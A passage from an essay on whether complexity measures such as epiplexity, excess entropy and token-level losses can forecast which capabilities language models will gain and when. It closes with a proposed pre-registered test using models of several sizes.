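A measure of structure might help by showing how much a model still has to learn, what it has to learn, or when it will learn it. Statistical complexity, C_μ, is a poor guide to how much is left because it describes the text, not the model. Its value is the same whether a model has learned nothing or nearly everything, and for language it is probably infinite. Excess entropy has the same two problems.

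Epiplexity is more promising because it measures what a predictor with limited computing power can learn. With the original Chinchilla constants, increasing the amount of text from one trillion to ten trillion tokens raises Finzi and colleagues' estimate of epiplexity from 62 billion to about 320 billion nats, while the loss falls only from 1.85 to 1.77 nats per token. A model could therefore learn about five times as much structure while its loss fell by less than 5%.

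But this calculation uses the same fitted constants as the loss forecast, so if the scaling law fails, both forecasts fail. The epiplexity figure therefore adds no independent evidence about what happens beyond the fitted data.

Epiplexity is more informative for comparing datasets, and the *PRECOCIAL* results are some evidence that it can rank them by how well they prepare a network for real text. Nobody has shown that it can measure how much structure today's best models still miss in ordinary text.

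### Which structure is it?

We can't identify a skill from a single number. The Golden Mean and Even processes have the same entropy rate and statistical complexity, but a predictor has to remember different things for each. Similarly, a long table of unrelated facts and a course in algebra could have equal epiplexity.

A complete ε-machine would contain this information, but no one can build one for English. The methods for recovering hidden states from a network's activations examine what the network has already learned, so at best they could identify a new ability after it forms.

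Finzi and colleagues' chess experiment is a small example of this difficulty. The model trained on the data with higher epiplexity did better on only one of the two new tasks, and no one could have predicted which from the epiplexity values alone.

Losses on individual tokens contain more of this information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging them discards useful signals, since some tokens can become easier to predict while others become harder. In the paper, a neural network trained to forecast benchmark accuracy from token-level losses does better than a standard formula based on average loss. This approach still requires a benchmark for the ability, but researchers could also read the passages where predictions are improving and try to work out what the model is learning.

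### When will a model learn it?

C_μ ignores computing time, so it can't be used to predict when a model will learn something. Finzi and colleagues' experiment with hidden starting cells showed that a tiny change to the program that generates the data can greatly increase the computing power a network needs. Two sources with the same C_μ could therefore differ enormously in how long a network takes to learn them.

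The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues does forecast timing, since it estimates how much text a model needs before it can use a clue n tokens back. But distance is only one part of a skill. A model may learn to close a bracket long before it learns to solve an equation, even when both depend on a symbol 40 tokens earlier.

If models learn skills in order of how often they help, as Michaud and colleagues propose, one could also estimate when a skill will appear by calculating how much text it requires. A skill that takes 1,000 examples to learn and appears once in every 10 billion tokens would require 10 trillion tokens. Michaud and colleagues knew the frequencies in their invented puzzles because they had set them. But for a skill such as finding a new proof, no one knows how many examples a model needs or even what counts as an example.

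Average loss helps little with either number. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a comment on LessWrong, Branwen suggests that the smooth loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. Each may be sudden, but they average out because they occur at different times. If so, the averaging that makes loss easy to extrapolate also hides when individual skills appear.

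None of the main studies of causal states, excess entropy or epiplexity discussed here forecast a specific ability before a language model had it. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent of a learning curve. Su and colleagues raised average accuracy slightly but did not predict which new abilities the model would gain. Such a forecast may exist elsewhere, but these studies have not shown that complexity can reveal coming capabilities.

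### How to test a forecast

A fair test would start with new text on which loss is still reducible. One way to find such text is to compare models of different sizes. Greene (2026) did this in *Compression and Intelligence*, using three Qwen3 models on recent news, a papal encyclical from May 2026 and James Joyce's novel *Finnegans Wake*.

| Text | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion | Fall from smallest to largest |
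|---|---|---|---|---|
| News from 2026 | 0.802 | 0.656 | 0.599 | 25% |
| Encyclical | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.560 | 21% |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 2.111 | 1.963 | 1.874 | 11% |

(Losses are in bits per byte.)

The news and the encyclical appeared about a year after the models, so the models could not have memorised them. A larger model's loss on the news was 0.2 bits per byte lower than the smallest model's, so the smallest model was at least that far above the floor. The largest model's distance from the floor is unknown. A test would therefore need models of several sizes trained with the same method, so that researchers could extrapolate the loss on each kind of text to the next size up.

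The next step would be to estimate how much structure in each kind of text the current model has yet to learn. Researchers could continue training the model on that text and measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as Finzi and colleagues do for untrained networks. Because training would start from the current model, the estimate would exclude most of what the model has already learned.

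The texts should come in pairs with about the same expected fall in loss but very different amounts of structure. For example, one might be a table of newly measured boiling points and the other a set of worked problems in an unfamiliar branch of mechanics. If structure matters, training on the mechanics problems should improve performance more on tasks outside the text. Without such pairs, a successful forecast might only confirm the well-established finding that lower loss goes with higher scores.

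People would then read the tokens on which larger models do better, name the skills those tokens require, and write new test problems for each skill. They would publish the expected scores before anyone trained the next model, so that they couldn't choose a threshold after seeing the results. A second group should make forecasts from average and token-level losses alone, since the structure measure is useful only if it improves on those forecasts.

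The next model should be larger but otherwise trained in the same way. Researchers could address nost's objection about prompts by briefly training the old and new models on the same few examples of each task before testing them. They could also repeat the test after giving both models the same reinforcement learning, because a base model may contain knowledge that it uses only after further training.

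If a forecaster tossed a coin to predict whether each of 20 skills would appear, they would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. Related skills tend to appear together, so a convincing test would need varied skills and more than one new model. Even that test would miss any ability nobody had thought to name, and Pachocki suspects the next important abilities may be among these.
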